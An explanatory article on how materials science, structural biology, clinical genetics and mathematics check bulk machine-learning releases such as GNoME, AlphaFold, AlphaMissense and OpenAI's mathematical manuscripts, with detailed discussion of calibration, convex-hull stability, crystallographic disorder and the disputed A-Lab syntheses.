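# How four sciences check machine predictions made in bulk: crystals, protein structures, genetic variants and mathematics

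## Four bulk releases and what it takes to check one entry

A machine-learning system for scientific prediction learns from cases that people have already worked out by experiment, calculation or argument, then predicts answers for cases that nobody has. Once built, it takes little effort to run, so its makers tend to run it on every case they can and publish the predictions together. The result is a bulk release, a set of predictions too large for experts to check entry by entry. Materials science, structural biology, clinical genetics and mathematics have each received at least one since 2021. Each field has had to decide which entries users can rely on without redoing the work the system was meant to save.

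### The releases

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced the output of GNoME, a group of neural networks that predict a crystal's energy. Each entry is a hypothetical inorganic crystal, given as a chemical formula and the positions of the atoms in its repeating unit. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) reports 2.2 million crystals that are stable relative to earlier databases, meaning that no mixture of the compounds in those databases with the same overall composition has a lower energy. When the new crystals are included in the comparison, about 381,000 remain stable, or on what materials scientists call the convex hull. The smaller number matters more to users, because DeepMind released the structures of only about 380,000 crystals (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*).

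The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database is much larger. DeepMind runs it with the European Bioinformatics Institute, part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL). Each entry is a three-dimensional model of a protein, which the AlphaFold system computes from the protein's amino acid sequence. The model is coloured by pLDDT, the system's own estimate of local accuracy. *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* (Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues, 2025) gives the size as over 200 million models, and *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier count of more than 214 million sequences. In March 2026 the database began to add complexes of two protein chains bound to each other. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, the project's partners had computed 30 million complexes. They added 1.7 million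 high-confidence ones to the main database and put 18 million lower-confidence ones in a separate bulk download.

AlphaMissense, also from DeepMind, scores missense variants, which are DNA changes that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Each entry pairs a variant with a score for how likely it is to cause disease. *AlphaMissenseR*, an article on software for working with the scores, describes the release as covering every missense variant that changing a single DNA letter can produce in some 19,000 human genes. The total is usually rounded to 71 million, as in the review article *Recent Advances in Genome Editing and Bioinformatics*. AlphaMissense classifies 89% of the variants as likely pathogenic (disease-causing) or likely benign and leaves the rest undecided.

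The most recent of the four releases is small by comparison. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. The company sorted them into 372 groups and had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each entry is a manuscript with a theorem and its proof, but it may not settle the problem it addresses. By the count in *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI presents 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. A database curator could easily handle 700 entries, but checking just one of these manuscripts may take a specialist months.

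### What a full check involves

To check a predicted crystal, a chemist has to make it. The chemist chooses starting compounds, grinds them together, heats the mixture (often several times) and then directs X-rays at the resulting powder. The atoms scatter the X-rays into a pattern of peaks, which the chemist compares with the pattern expected from the predicted structure. The measurement takes minutes or hours. Finding a recipe that works takes most of the time, and Merchant and Cubuk write of "months of painstaking experimentation" behind a new stable crystal. At three months each, the 381,000 predicted crystals would keep a thousand chemists busy for 95 years. A failed attempt is also less informative than a successful one, because the compound may not exist or the recipe may have been wrong.

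To check a predicted protein structure, a laboratory first has to get cells to produce the protein in quantity and then purify it. In X-ray crystallography, researchers then try to get the protein to form crystals, which some proteins never do. In cryo-electron microscopy, they freeze it in a thin film and combine many thousands of noisy images. They then fit an atomic model to the data. The work may take weeks for an easy protein and years for a difficult one. *Application of artificial intelligence large language models in drug target discovery*, a review, puts the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures since 1971, at about 240,000 structures of some 70,000 different proteins. The AlphaFold Database contains more than 800 times as many structures, all of them predicted.

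A variant is harder still to check, because money cannot always buy the evidence. Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, list the kinds of evidence that a clinical laboratory weighs: genetic data, functional experiments, computational predictions, observations of patients, and the variant's frequency in the population. Rules then combine these into one of five classes, from pathogenic through uncertain significance to benign. Only high frequency in the population, which points to a harmless variant, is sufficient on its own. An analyst may be able to review a variant's existing records in an afternoon, but most of the 71 million variants have none, so the laboratory can only wait for patients to turn up or test the altered protein itself. *Genetic variant classification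 by predicted protein structure* describes such a test for IRF6, a gene whose damage can cause cleft lip and palate. The researchers tested whether each of 37 variants could restore normal development in zebrafish that lacked a working copy of the gene.

Mathematicians can check a proof without a laboratory, by reading it line by line to confirm that each step follows from the ones before it and that every theorem it borrows applies. For a long paper in a specialised area this commonly takes months, and few people are competent to do it. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a note on its attempts at ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledged that correctness there is "hard to establish without expert review". The October manuscripts include a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the spacing of the prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Another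 manuscript, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that it depends on two other new results from the same release, which also have to be checked. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Verge, includes an estimate that mathematicians will need years to make sense of the whole release.

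Producing an entry takes far fewer resources than checking one. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000. (The zeta-function proof did not come from the standard procedure and probably cost much more.) For the protein complexes, EMBL estimates that recreating the data would take 17 million hours on graphics processors, which is less than an hour for each of the 20 to 30 million predictions. No field can hire enough checkers to keep up, so each falls back on less demanding checks and on statistics.

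### The vocabulary of checking, with one example

Researchers check a prediction against ground truth, which is the answer from an independent and more trusted method. The diffraction pattern of a real powder, an experimental protein structure or a clinical classification can serve as ground truth. It can still be wrong or misleading. Chemists sometimes misread diffraction patterns, and results in zebrafish may not apply to human patients.

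A confidence score is a system's numerical estimate of how likely or how accurate its prediction is. AlphaFold and AlphaMissense both supply one. The nearest equivalent for the mathematical manuscripts is a yes-or-no mark for whether a computer-checkable version of the proof exists, together with a general warning, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

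A score means little until somebody calibrates it by measuring how often predictions with that score are right in cases with known answers. Suppose 200 variants with known effects score between 0.8 and 0.9, and 120 of them are harmful. A score in that range then means a 60% chance of harm among variants like these, not 80% to 90%.

In the three natural sciences, the validation subset, meaning the cases with known answers, is tiny. Merchant and colleagues found 736 GNoME structures that other laboratories had independently made, about 0.2% of the 381,000. The 70,000 proteins with experimental structures are less than 0.1% of known sequences. ClinVar, the public archive of clinical variant classifications, has validated classifications for a little over 80,000 missense variants, or about 0.1% of those possible. None of these subsets is a random sample, because chemists make the compounds they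 expect to be able to make, and geneticists study the genes they already connect with disease. The 736 matches also include only successes, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them without a count of the predicted crystals that somebody tried and failed to make.

A skewed subset can make calibration unreliable. Bergquist and colleagues declined to recommend the cutoffs they got for EVE, another variant predictor, even though the cutoffs looked usable. EVE had scores for only some of the genes in their set, which left about half of the benign variants unscored, and the missing genes had an unusual ratio of harmful to harmless variants.

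Precision and recall describe how well a predictor does when a user accepts every prediction above a chosen cutoff. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of correct predictions that are accepted or, for variants, the share of harmful ones that the predictor identifies. Merchant and colleagues call precision the "hit rate", and theirs rose from under 6% to over 80% as GNoME trained. They used a quantum-mechanical calculation as the ground truth, not a laboratory experiment.

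Precision depends not only on the predictor but also on the base rate, the share of true cases in the population being tested. The table shows the results for 10,000 variants at three base rates, using a hypothetical predictor that flags 90% of harmful variants and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones. The middle rate, 4.41%, is the estimate that Bergquist and colleagues use for the chance that a missense variant is pathogenic before any evidence about it is considered.

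| Base rate | Harmful variants | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 4.41% | 441 | 397 | 956 | 29% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The predictor is the same in every row, and its recall is always 90%. Only the supply of harmless variants changes, and with it the number of false alarms. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b, the general formula is

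precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b)).

To get back to 90% precision at a base rate of 4.41% without losing recall, the predictor would have to flag fewer than 0.5% of harmless variants instead of 10%. In practice, a user raises the cutoff and misses more of the harmful variants.

The same arithmetic applies to AlphaMissense. Its standard cutoff gives 90% precision on ClinVar and labels 32% of all possible missense variants likely pathogenic. If only 4.41% of them were pathogenic, at most 14% of those labels could be right, even if the model caught every pathogenic one. That limit is probably too low, because Bergquist and colleagues are concerned with variants that turn up in people, whereas the 71 million possible variants include changes so damaging that few carriers would survive to be sequenced. Still, the 90% is the precision on ClinVar, not on the whole release.

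Error rates can also differ between genes. Zebrafish experiments found 18 of the 37 IRF6 variants to be benign, but AlphaMissense had called 15 of those pathogenic, a false-positive rate of 83%. It also called all 19 harmful variants pathogenic, so its recall was perfect, but its precision was 56% (19 of 34). A low base rate doesn't explain the low precision, since about half the variants were harmful. Eighteen benign variants are a small sample, and the false-positive rate may be much lower for other genes, but a user whose patient had an IRF6 variant would have learned almost nothing from a "likely pathogenic" label.

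### What to ask of a check

A check often tests a narrower property than the one a user cares about. Calculating a crystal's energy tests whether the crystal would be stable against its known competitors, but not whether anyone can make it. Checking a proof can confirm that it establishes its theorem, but doesn't give mathematicians an understanding of its ideas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects new uses to come from the ideas in the 372 results only if and when mathematicians understand them.

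Coverage matters just as much, because a user checking a particular entry wants to know whether the check covered that entry or only others like it. The energy calculation covered every crystal that GNoME's makers counted as stable, while the match with laboratory work covered 736. By Signal Desk's figures, computer-checkable proofs in the language Lean cover the main results of 300 of the 719 manuscripts in the mathematical release, which had 722 before OpenAI withdrew three.

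Checks also differ in how independent they are of the model. AlphaFold's confidence score comes from the same network as the structure, so one flaw in the network can make both wrong. The dependence is less obvious in GNoME. The calculations that confirmed its predictions are separate from the network, but the network was trained to reproduce their results, and the results of each round were added to its training data. The calculations can therefore reveal where the network reproduces them poorly, but not errors in the calculations themselves.

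Finally, some errors pass a check however carefully people apply it. Tsitsa and colleagues compared the 20,504 full-length human entries in the AlphaFold Database with the June 2025 edition of UniProt, the reference catalogue of protein sequences, and found that 631 of them, about 3%, conflicted with it. UniProt had changed since AlphaFold's makers took their sequences from it in 2021. A model of an outdated sequence can still have an excellent confidence score, because the score measures only how well AlphaFold folded the sequence it received. The update that Bertoni and colleagues describe brought the database back into line with the June 2025 edition.

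## Crystals: computed energies as a filter for stability

The energy calculation behind GNoME's list of stable crystals typically takes hours of computing per crystal. It tests only whether a perfectly ordered crystal would decompose at absolute zero, and a chemist needs to know much more to make the compound.

### Density functional theory and the convex hull

The calculation uses density functional theory (DFT). A crystal's energy depends mostly on how its electrons are arranged around the atomic nuclei. Quantum mechanics gives an equation for this, but nobody can solve it exactly for a real crystal, because every electron repels every other. DFT works instead with the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point in space. The density determines the lowest energy exactly in principle, but one term, which covers how electrons avoid each other, has no known exact formula,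 so physicists use approximations called functionals.

A DFT program starts from a proposed structure, calculates its energy and the force on each atom, moves the atoms slightly and repeats until the forces nearly vanish. The result is an energy per atom, in electronvolts (eV) or thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). For scale, the typical energy of heat motion at room temperature is about 25 meV. DFT uses up to 45% of the computing time on Archer2, a British national supercomputer, according to *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025).

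An energy only tells a chemist something when there are other energies to compare it with. Take two elements, A and B, and set the energy of each pure element at 0. Suppose DFT puts the compound AB at −0.50 eV per atom and A₃B at −0.20. A₃B has a lower energy than the pure elements, so it won't separate into them, but it could still turn into a mixture of AB and leftover A. Four atoms of A₃B would give two atoms' worth of AB and two atoms of A:

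(2 × −0.50 + 2 × 0) / 4 = −0.25 eV per atom.

The mixture is 0.05 eV lower, so A₃B is unstable by 50 meV per atom. On a graph of energy against composition, the convex hull is the line that runs under all the points like a tight string, touching only the stable compounds. A₃B lies 50 meV above it. (With three or more elements the line becomes a surface, but the comparison works in the same way.)

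Now suppose somebody adds A₂B, at −0.40 eV per atom. A₃B can turn into A₂B and A, and that mixture has an energy of (3 × −0.40 + 1 × 0) / 4 = −0.30 eV per atom. A₃B is now 100 meV per atom above the hull, although its own energy has not changed. If its energy had been −0.27 eV per atom, it would have counted as stable before A₂B was added and unstable afterwards.

This is how GNoME's 2.2 million crystals were reduced to 381,000, with most of them displaced by other crystals in the same release. The release also displaced at least 5,000 older entries from the hull, and Merchant and colleagues expect future discoveries to displace some of theirs. "Stable" therefore means that nobody has yet computed a better competitor, which may be a weak test for a little-explored combination of elements.

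### How GNoME produced its list

DFT is too slow to run on every conceivable crystal, so Merchant and colleagues trained neural networks to predict its results and ran DFT only on promising candidates. They started from 2021 snapshots of two public databases of computed crystals, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database.

The researchers generated candidates in two ways. The first was to replace some of the elements in known crystals with others. A program could replace all of an element's atoms or only some, in patterns that fitted the crystal's symmetry, and it produced more than a billion candidates over the whole project. The second way started with only a chemical formula. If a network predicted that the formula was within 50 meV per atom of stability, a program generated 100 random arrangements of its atoms to test with DFT.

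The networks that screened the candidate structures represent a crystal as a graph that links each atom to those less than 4 ångströms (0.4 nanometres) away. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that encodes its element. The network updates each atom's list several times using the lists of neighbouring atoms, then combines all the lists into one energy for the whole crystal. Merchant and colleagues ran ten networks on each candidate and discarded those whose median predicted energy was too far above the hull. Where several candidates shared a formula, they ran DFT only on the one with the lowest predicted energy.

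The DFT results showed which candidates were stable and were added to the training data for the next round. New stable crystals also became starting points for further substitutions. Over six rounds, the networks' average error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. The final hit rate of over 80% applies to candidates with a known structure. For candidates with only a formula, the rate rose from under 3% to 33%. Merchant and colleagues put the hit rate in earlier work at about 1%.

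All the main calculations used a functional called PBE, which gives up some accuracy for speed. Merchant and colleagues recalculated crystals with r²SCAN, a more accurate functional that takes about five times as long. Of the new crystals with two or three elements, 84% were still stable, compared with 90% for the Materials Project. Of the four-element crystals they tested, 86.8% were still stable. If the rest of the list followed the same pattern, r²SCAN would remove 50,000 to 60,000 of the 381,000.

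They also compared the list with other people's work since the snapshots. The Materials Project had added 3,182 compositions. GNoME's database contained 2,202 of them, and 91% of those had the same structure in both databases. The 736 laboratory matches came from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of experimentally determined inorganic structures.

### What the energy leaves out

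Chemists make most inorganic compounds at several hundred degrees or more, where energy alone doesn't determine which structure forms. A material tends towards the lowest free energy, which is its energy minus temperature times entropy. Heat therefore favours disordered arrangements, in which different elements share the same crystal sites at random, because they have more entropy than ordered ones. GNoME's calculations give every atom a fixed place, so they leave out this disorder.

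TbSmSeO₂, a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen on GNoME's list, shows how much this can matter. The predicted structure puts terbium and samarium on separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and nearly the same radius (0.92 and 0.96 ångströms). If they shared the sites at random, the free energy would fall by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin that is about 60 meV per metal site, or 24 meV per atom averaged over the compound. The ordered structure would need an energy advantage at least that large, which is unlikely for such similar metals.

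The example comes from *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (Cheetham and Seshadri, 2024), the best-known criticism of the release. The two chemists read the first 250 of the 2,047 entries in GNoME Explorer, a section of the Materials Project with fuller details, and then drew ten entries at random from the main list, which then had 384,870. They found implausible metal ordering throughout. With the metals disordered, TbSmSeO₂ would have the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂. So the error gives a compound the wrong structure and also makes it look more novel than it is.

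Symmetry statistics for the whole list support them. Ordering similar metals on separate sites lowers a crystal's symmetry. The four most common symmetry types on the list, which cover about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Only one of the 24 most common types in the ICSD lacks one, and it accounts for 1% of structures. GNoME's method of generating candidates probably contributed to this difference. Merchant and colleagues traced 232,477 of the 381,000 crystals to partial replacement, which puts a second element on some of a crystal's equivalent sites in a fixed pattern.

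Other problems are easier to filter out. Cheetham and Seshadri counted 18,138 entries containing promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that exist only in minute quantities. Another 23,529 contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these compounds make up about 11% of the list, and few laboratories could or would make them. The list also includes chemical oddities such as TbSmF₃₀, whose predicted structure has whole fluorine molecules trapped inside it. Cheetham and Seshadri suspect that the calculations work badly for elements that are normally gases.

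They found a known structure type for each of the ten random entries, usually one with higher symmetry than GNoME had assigned. But a sample of ten is too small to rule out thousands of new structures. Merchant and colleagues report 45,500 new structure types, which would make up at least 12% of the list. If 12% of entries had new structure types, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 28% of the time. Many of the 45,500 may nevertheless be ordered versions of familiar structures.

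404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* quotes DeepMind's reply: "We stand by all claims made in Google DeepMind's GNoME paper." The company pointed to the hundreds of predicted crystals that other laboratories had made, and said that putting different elements into known structures was part of the design. This fairly answers the complaint about novelty, since many useful compounds are variations on old ones, but it doesn't address disorder. Cheetham and Seshadri thought the overall compositions credible and the underlying approach sound. *AI makes mistakes with duplicate structures that haunt crystallography databases* reports that critics called for the GNoME paper to be retracted two years after publication, saying that many of its supposedly new crystals were duplicates.

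*Learning Crystallographic Disorder* (Jakob, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) found disorder in 47% of the ICSD's 219,719 entries, which is too many to treat as exceptions. Ordered crystals are the majority among compounds of up to three elements, but disordered ones increasingly outnumber them as the number of elements rises beyond that. This is a problem for GNoME, which expanded the list of known crystals most among those with more than four elements. Jakob and colleagues trained a network to predict from a compound's formula alone whether it will be disordered. The network was right for 90% of test cases, compared with the 65% it would have got right by always answering "ordered". They have applied it to the Materials Project and GNoME, where it can mark the entries whose hull energies are less trustworthy.

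The energy also doesn't show how to make a compound. The starting materials may react faster to form something else, so that the stable product never appears. Conversely, many real compounds lie above the hull. *SynCoTrain* (2024) notes that chemists can often make these under other conditions, where they are the most stable form. Diamond, for example, forms under high pressure and survives at atmospheric pressure. Merchant and colleagues list synthesis, atomic vibrations and changes of structure with temperature among their open problems.

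A stable compound is not necessarily useful, either. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 promising lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri object that the proposed compounds contain ions such as telluride and iodide, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltages.

### Why small errors still produce false positives

The effect of an average error of 11 meV per atom depends on how far the crystals lie from the hull. An error of 30 meV can make a crystal 20 meV above the hull appear stable, but not one 200 meV above it. Most candidates in a typical search are close to the hull, and the search keeps those whose energies happen to be predicted too low.

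Riebesell and colleagues built Matbench Discovery, a public benchmark, to measure this. A model receives about 215,000 crystal structures before DFT has adjusted the atoms, and must predict which ones DFT will place on or below the Materials Project's hull. DFT places about 33,000 of them, or 15%, there. They use the term "triangle of peril" for the region where a model's average error exceeds the distance to the hull. They also found that the models are biased towards predicting stability, possibly because the crystals in the training data were unusually stable.

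A lower average error doesn't guarantee better choices. One version of a network called CGCNN had an average error of 138 meV per atom and a precision of 44%. A modified version reduced the error to 113 meV per atom, but its precision fell to 39%. This happened because its predictions clustered more tightly around the hull, where a small error can change whether a crystal is classified as stable.

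The models have improved a great deal. The table uses scores from the Matbench Discovery leaderboard in November 2026 and from the site's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics*. The false-positive counts and the last model's recall are approximations derived from those scores.

| Model | Added | Average error (meV per atom) | Precision | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| M3GNet | 2022 | 75 | 44% | 80% | 34,000 |
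| CHGNet | 2023 | 63 | 51% | 76% | 24,000 |
| NequIP-GNoME | 2024 | 35 | 84% | 81% | 5,000 |
| DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 2026 | 17 | 93% | 94% | 2,300 |

NequIP-GNoME was trained on GNoME's calculations, but its error here is three times the 11 meV that Merchant and colleagues reported. The two figures come from different networks and different tests, and the 11 meV applies to structures that DFT had already adjusted. An average error measured on one set of crystals does not reliably predict the error on another.

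Even a perfect score would mean only that a model could replace DFT. The benchmark has the same limits as the DFT calculations it uses as ground truth, and Riebesell and colleagues themselves warn that small repeating units can impose artificial order on disordered materials.

### Does a better generator help?

Many newer systems generate crystals without starting from a known structure. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, compared four of them with two older methods. One older method puts randomly chosen elements into known structure types, provided the charges balance. The other, ion exchange, replaces ions in stable compounds with ones likely to fit, and closely resembles GNoME's substitutions. For each method, they took 500 crystals absent from the Materials Project and calculated their energies with DFT.

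Ion exchange produced stable crystals far more often than the other methods, at a rate of 9.2%. The rate was 3.0% for MatterGen, Microsoft's generator, between 1.8% and 2.4% for the other three generators, and 1.4% for random substitution. MatterGen's developers had reported about 38%, but they counted anything within 100 meV per atom of the hull as stable. Szymanski and Bartel required crystals to be on the hull, and they retrained MatterGen on a smaller dataset so that all the generators had similar data. With more data, its rate rose to 5.4%. The generators produced some structure types that the older methods can't, but none of those crystals was stable.

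Szymanski and Bartel then used CHGNet to screen candidates before running DFT. Among the candidates that passed, the stable share rose to 15.2% for ion exchange and 22.4% for FTCP, one of the generators. These gains took very little computing, but both shares are well below CHGNet's 51% precision on Matbench Discovery. A lower base rate explains part of the difference. Only 9.2% of the ion-exchange candidates were stable, so with the recall and false-positive rate from the benchmark, CHGNet's precision would have been about 37%. The actual 15.2% was less than half that, even though CHGNet's average error on those candidates was only 47 meV. On crystals from MatterGen, the average error was about 155 meV. So a user can't assume that a filter will be as precise on a new generator's output as it was on a benchmark.

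Some evaluations now use machine-learning models in place of DFT, which makes large comparisons practical but means that the energies treated as ground truth are themselves predictions. LeMaterial's *LeMat-GenBench*, a benchmark for crystal generators, takes its energies from three such models. Its maintainers recomputed all stability figures in November 2026 after correcting the set.

### Predicting whether chemists can make a compound

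Several groups have tried to predict synthesisability, meaning whether a laboratory could make a compound, directly from its formula or structure, but no general theory exists to guide them. According to the review *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025), this is why generators can't use synthesisability as a constraint and researchers can only assess it afterwards. Simple chemical rules don't help much either. *SynCoTrain* notes that more than half of the experimentally made materials in the Materials Project break them.

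A machine-learning model would normally learn from compounds that chemists can make and compounds that they can't. The first group is easy to collect, but the second hardly exists, because chemists rarely publish failures and a failed attempt doesn't prove that another recipe wouldn't work. Most groups therefore use positive-unlabelled learning, which *Bridging the Synthesizability Gap in Perovskites* (2025) describes in detail. The program takes all the known compounds and an equal number of randomly chosen hypothetical ones, temporarily treats the hypothetical ones as failures, and trains a classifier. It repeats this many times with different random choices, then combines the classifiers' results into a final score for each compound, so that no single arbitrary label decides the score.

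These models are harder to test than to train. Researchers can measure a model's recall by hiding some known compounds and seeing how many it recovers. Recall isn't enough on its own, because a model that labelled every compound makeable would score perfectly. Precision can't be measured this way, because a hypothetical compound with a high score may be a mistake or may be makeable but not yet made. The benchmark in *Compiling Chemical Knowledge into Executable Descriptors for Materials Prediction* (2026) has 38,347 reported structures and 61,847 unlabelled ones. Any estimate of precision on it depends on an assumption about how many of the unlabelled structures could be made.

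*Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025), by an outside group, applies such a model to 554,054 GNoME structures within 1 meV per atom of the hull and reports that 347,833, or 63%, score above 0.5 for synthesisability. That figure is suspect because 81% of the four-element structures that passed contain three or more metals, compared with 23% of the four-element compounds that chemists have made. The model seems to have passed many of the multi-metal crystals that Cheetham and Seshadri would expect to be disordered.

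Laboratory trials are more informative because they can fail. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, scored compounds from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria, another large computed database, and found several hundred that looked highly makeable. They predicted recipes, tried to make 16 targets and succeeded with seven. The experiments took three days. The success rate was 44%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be between 23% and 67%. This result also applies only to compounds chosen from the top of the ranking, not to a typical entry.

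No large crystal release appears to give each entry a calibrated probability that a chemist could make it. Entries in GNoME Explorer list a composition, a symmetry type, atomic positions, a formation energy and sometimes tentative ionic charges. Outside groups have added scores from 0 to 1, but these are not calibrated probabilities. To calibrate them, a laboratory would have to pick compounds at random from each range of scores, try several recipes for each and publish both the failures and the successes.

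## Crystals: laboratory checks of identity and novelty

A synthesis attempt produces a powder that a chemist must then identify. It may be the predicted crystal, a disordered version of it, a mixture of familiar compounds or leftover starting material. Even if it matches the prediction, someone may have made it decades ago. The two best-known laboratory confirmations of computer-predicted crystals, from the A-Lab in Berkeley and Microsoft's MatterGen, drew objections on these grounds.

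### How a powder pattern identifies a compound

X-rays that scatter from successive layers of atoms reinforce each other only at certain angles, which Bragg's law gives:

λ = 2d sin θ.

Here λ is the X-ray wavelength, d is the spacing of the layers and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. A diffractometer plots the scattered intensity against 2θ. The usual copper source emits X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, so layers 4.95 ångströms apart produce a peak at 17.9 degrees. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms that unit contains and where they are.

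A powder consists of many small grains pointing in all directions, so its diffraction pattern loses the directions in which the X-rays scattered. Peaks overlap, and different structures can give the same pattern. Diffraction from a single crystal keeps the directions, but the chemist first has to grow a suitable crystal.

Chemists usually interpret a powder pattern by Rietveld refinement. They choose a candidate structure for each compound they think is present and calculate the pattern that the mixture would give. A program then adjusts the model until the calculated curve is as close as possible to the measured one. It can change the size of the repeating unit, the positions of the atoms, the share of each site that each element occupies, the distance the atoms vibrate and the proportions of the compounds. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

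R_wp = √[ Σ w (y_obs − y_calc)² / Σ w y_obs² ],

where y_obs and y_calc are the measured and calculated intensities at each angle and w gives more weight to the more precise measurements. Another measure, χ² (chi-squared), compares the mismatch with the random noise in counting X-rays. A value near 1 means that noise could account for all of it.

Neither number is enough to identify a compound. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, point out that a missing peak can rule out a whole structure but may raise χ² no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does. Refinement also tests only the structures somebody gives the program. A good fit to a new compound is therefore weak evidence until the chemist has shown that the known compounds likely to form under the same conditions fit worse.

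Disorder makes this comparison difficult. If two metals, A and B, occupy the same kind of site and are mixed at random, every site scatters X-rays like an average of the two. If they alternate, the repeating unit usually becomes larger and extra peaks appear. Atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to their number of electrons, Z, so in the simplest alternating arrangement the extra peaks are about (Z_A − Z_B)² / (Z_A + Z_B)² as strong as the main ones. This ratio is 8% for nickel (28 electrons) and antimony (51), which is easy to measure, but only 0.04% for iron (26) and cobalt (27), which is too weak to distinguish from noise.

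In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) had this problem with two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt. They calculated that the ordering peaks would be at most 0.04% as intense as the strongest peak, and the ordered and disordered models fitted the data equally well. Neutron diffraction can often distinguish such metals because neutron scattering doesn't depend on the number of electrons, but few laboratories have a neutron source.

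### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes and measures inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, originally reported that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, lay on the convex hull or within 10 meV per atom of it, and had been checked against DeepMind's data. Models trained on published syntheses generated up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the starting powders, heated them, ground the products and put them in a diffractometer. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the results to choose further recipes. Only 30% of the roughly 350 recipes tried produced their target.

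Programs also interpreted the patterns. Neural networks first identified the compounds in each sample. For the targets, they had to rely on patterns simulated from DFT structures, whose volumes are on average 4.3% larger than those of real crystals. This error shifts the peaks, so the team trained more networks to correct the volumes, which reduced the average error on test structures to 1.8%. A second program then carried out the Rietveld refinement. According to the supplement to the A-Lab paper, the team trained it by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R_wp in few steps. It was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of one compound, Li₂MnO₃. The program could adjust the size of the repeating unit, the grain size, the strain and the proportions of the compounds, but not which elements occupied which sites, so it could not make an ordered model disordered.

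Leeman and colleagues, chemists at Princeton and University College London led by Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, raised objections soon after publication. They analysed 43 products in detail, two of which had needed human help. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. They found at least one of four kinds of error in 35 of the other 36, and many samples had more than one.

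| Error | Samples affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| The model fits the pattern very poorly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, with several peaks unexplained |
| The refined structure differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but refined as disordered |
| Nothing shows the predicted order, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The compound is correctly identified but already reported | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

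In some cases the measured pattern contradicts the prediction. The predicted form of Zn₃Ni₄(SbO₆)₂, one of the seven partial successes, has nickel and antimony on separate sites, which should produce a very strong peak at 17.9 degrees. The measured pattern lacks this peak and matches a disordered compound that chemists reported in 2003. In other cases the pattern is not enough to tell whether the material is ordered. Tin and antimony differ by one electron, so the ordered and disordered forms of Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ give almost identical patterns. The disordered form is related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would reveal ordering lies at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's measurements started at 10 degrees.

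Chemists can recognise a known material from the size of its repeating unit, as the example of Mg₃NiO₄ shows. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same structure and mix in any proportion, and the edge length of the mixture's repeating unit changes almost linearly with its composition. The edge is 4.214 ångströms long in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. In the A-Lab's sample it was 4.203, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value. A random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms would have that edge length, and chemists have studied such mixtures for many years.

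Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made no new compounds. They found that it had made three compounds as predicted, but that other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. They reconstructed the patterns from published graphs, said that others could improve on their fits, and for some samples offered only a possible match with known compounds. They show convincingly that the A-Lab's claims lacked support, but not that every alternative they suggest is right.

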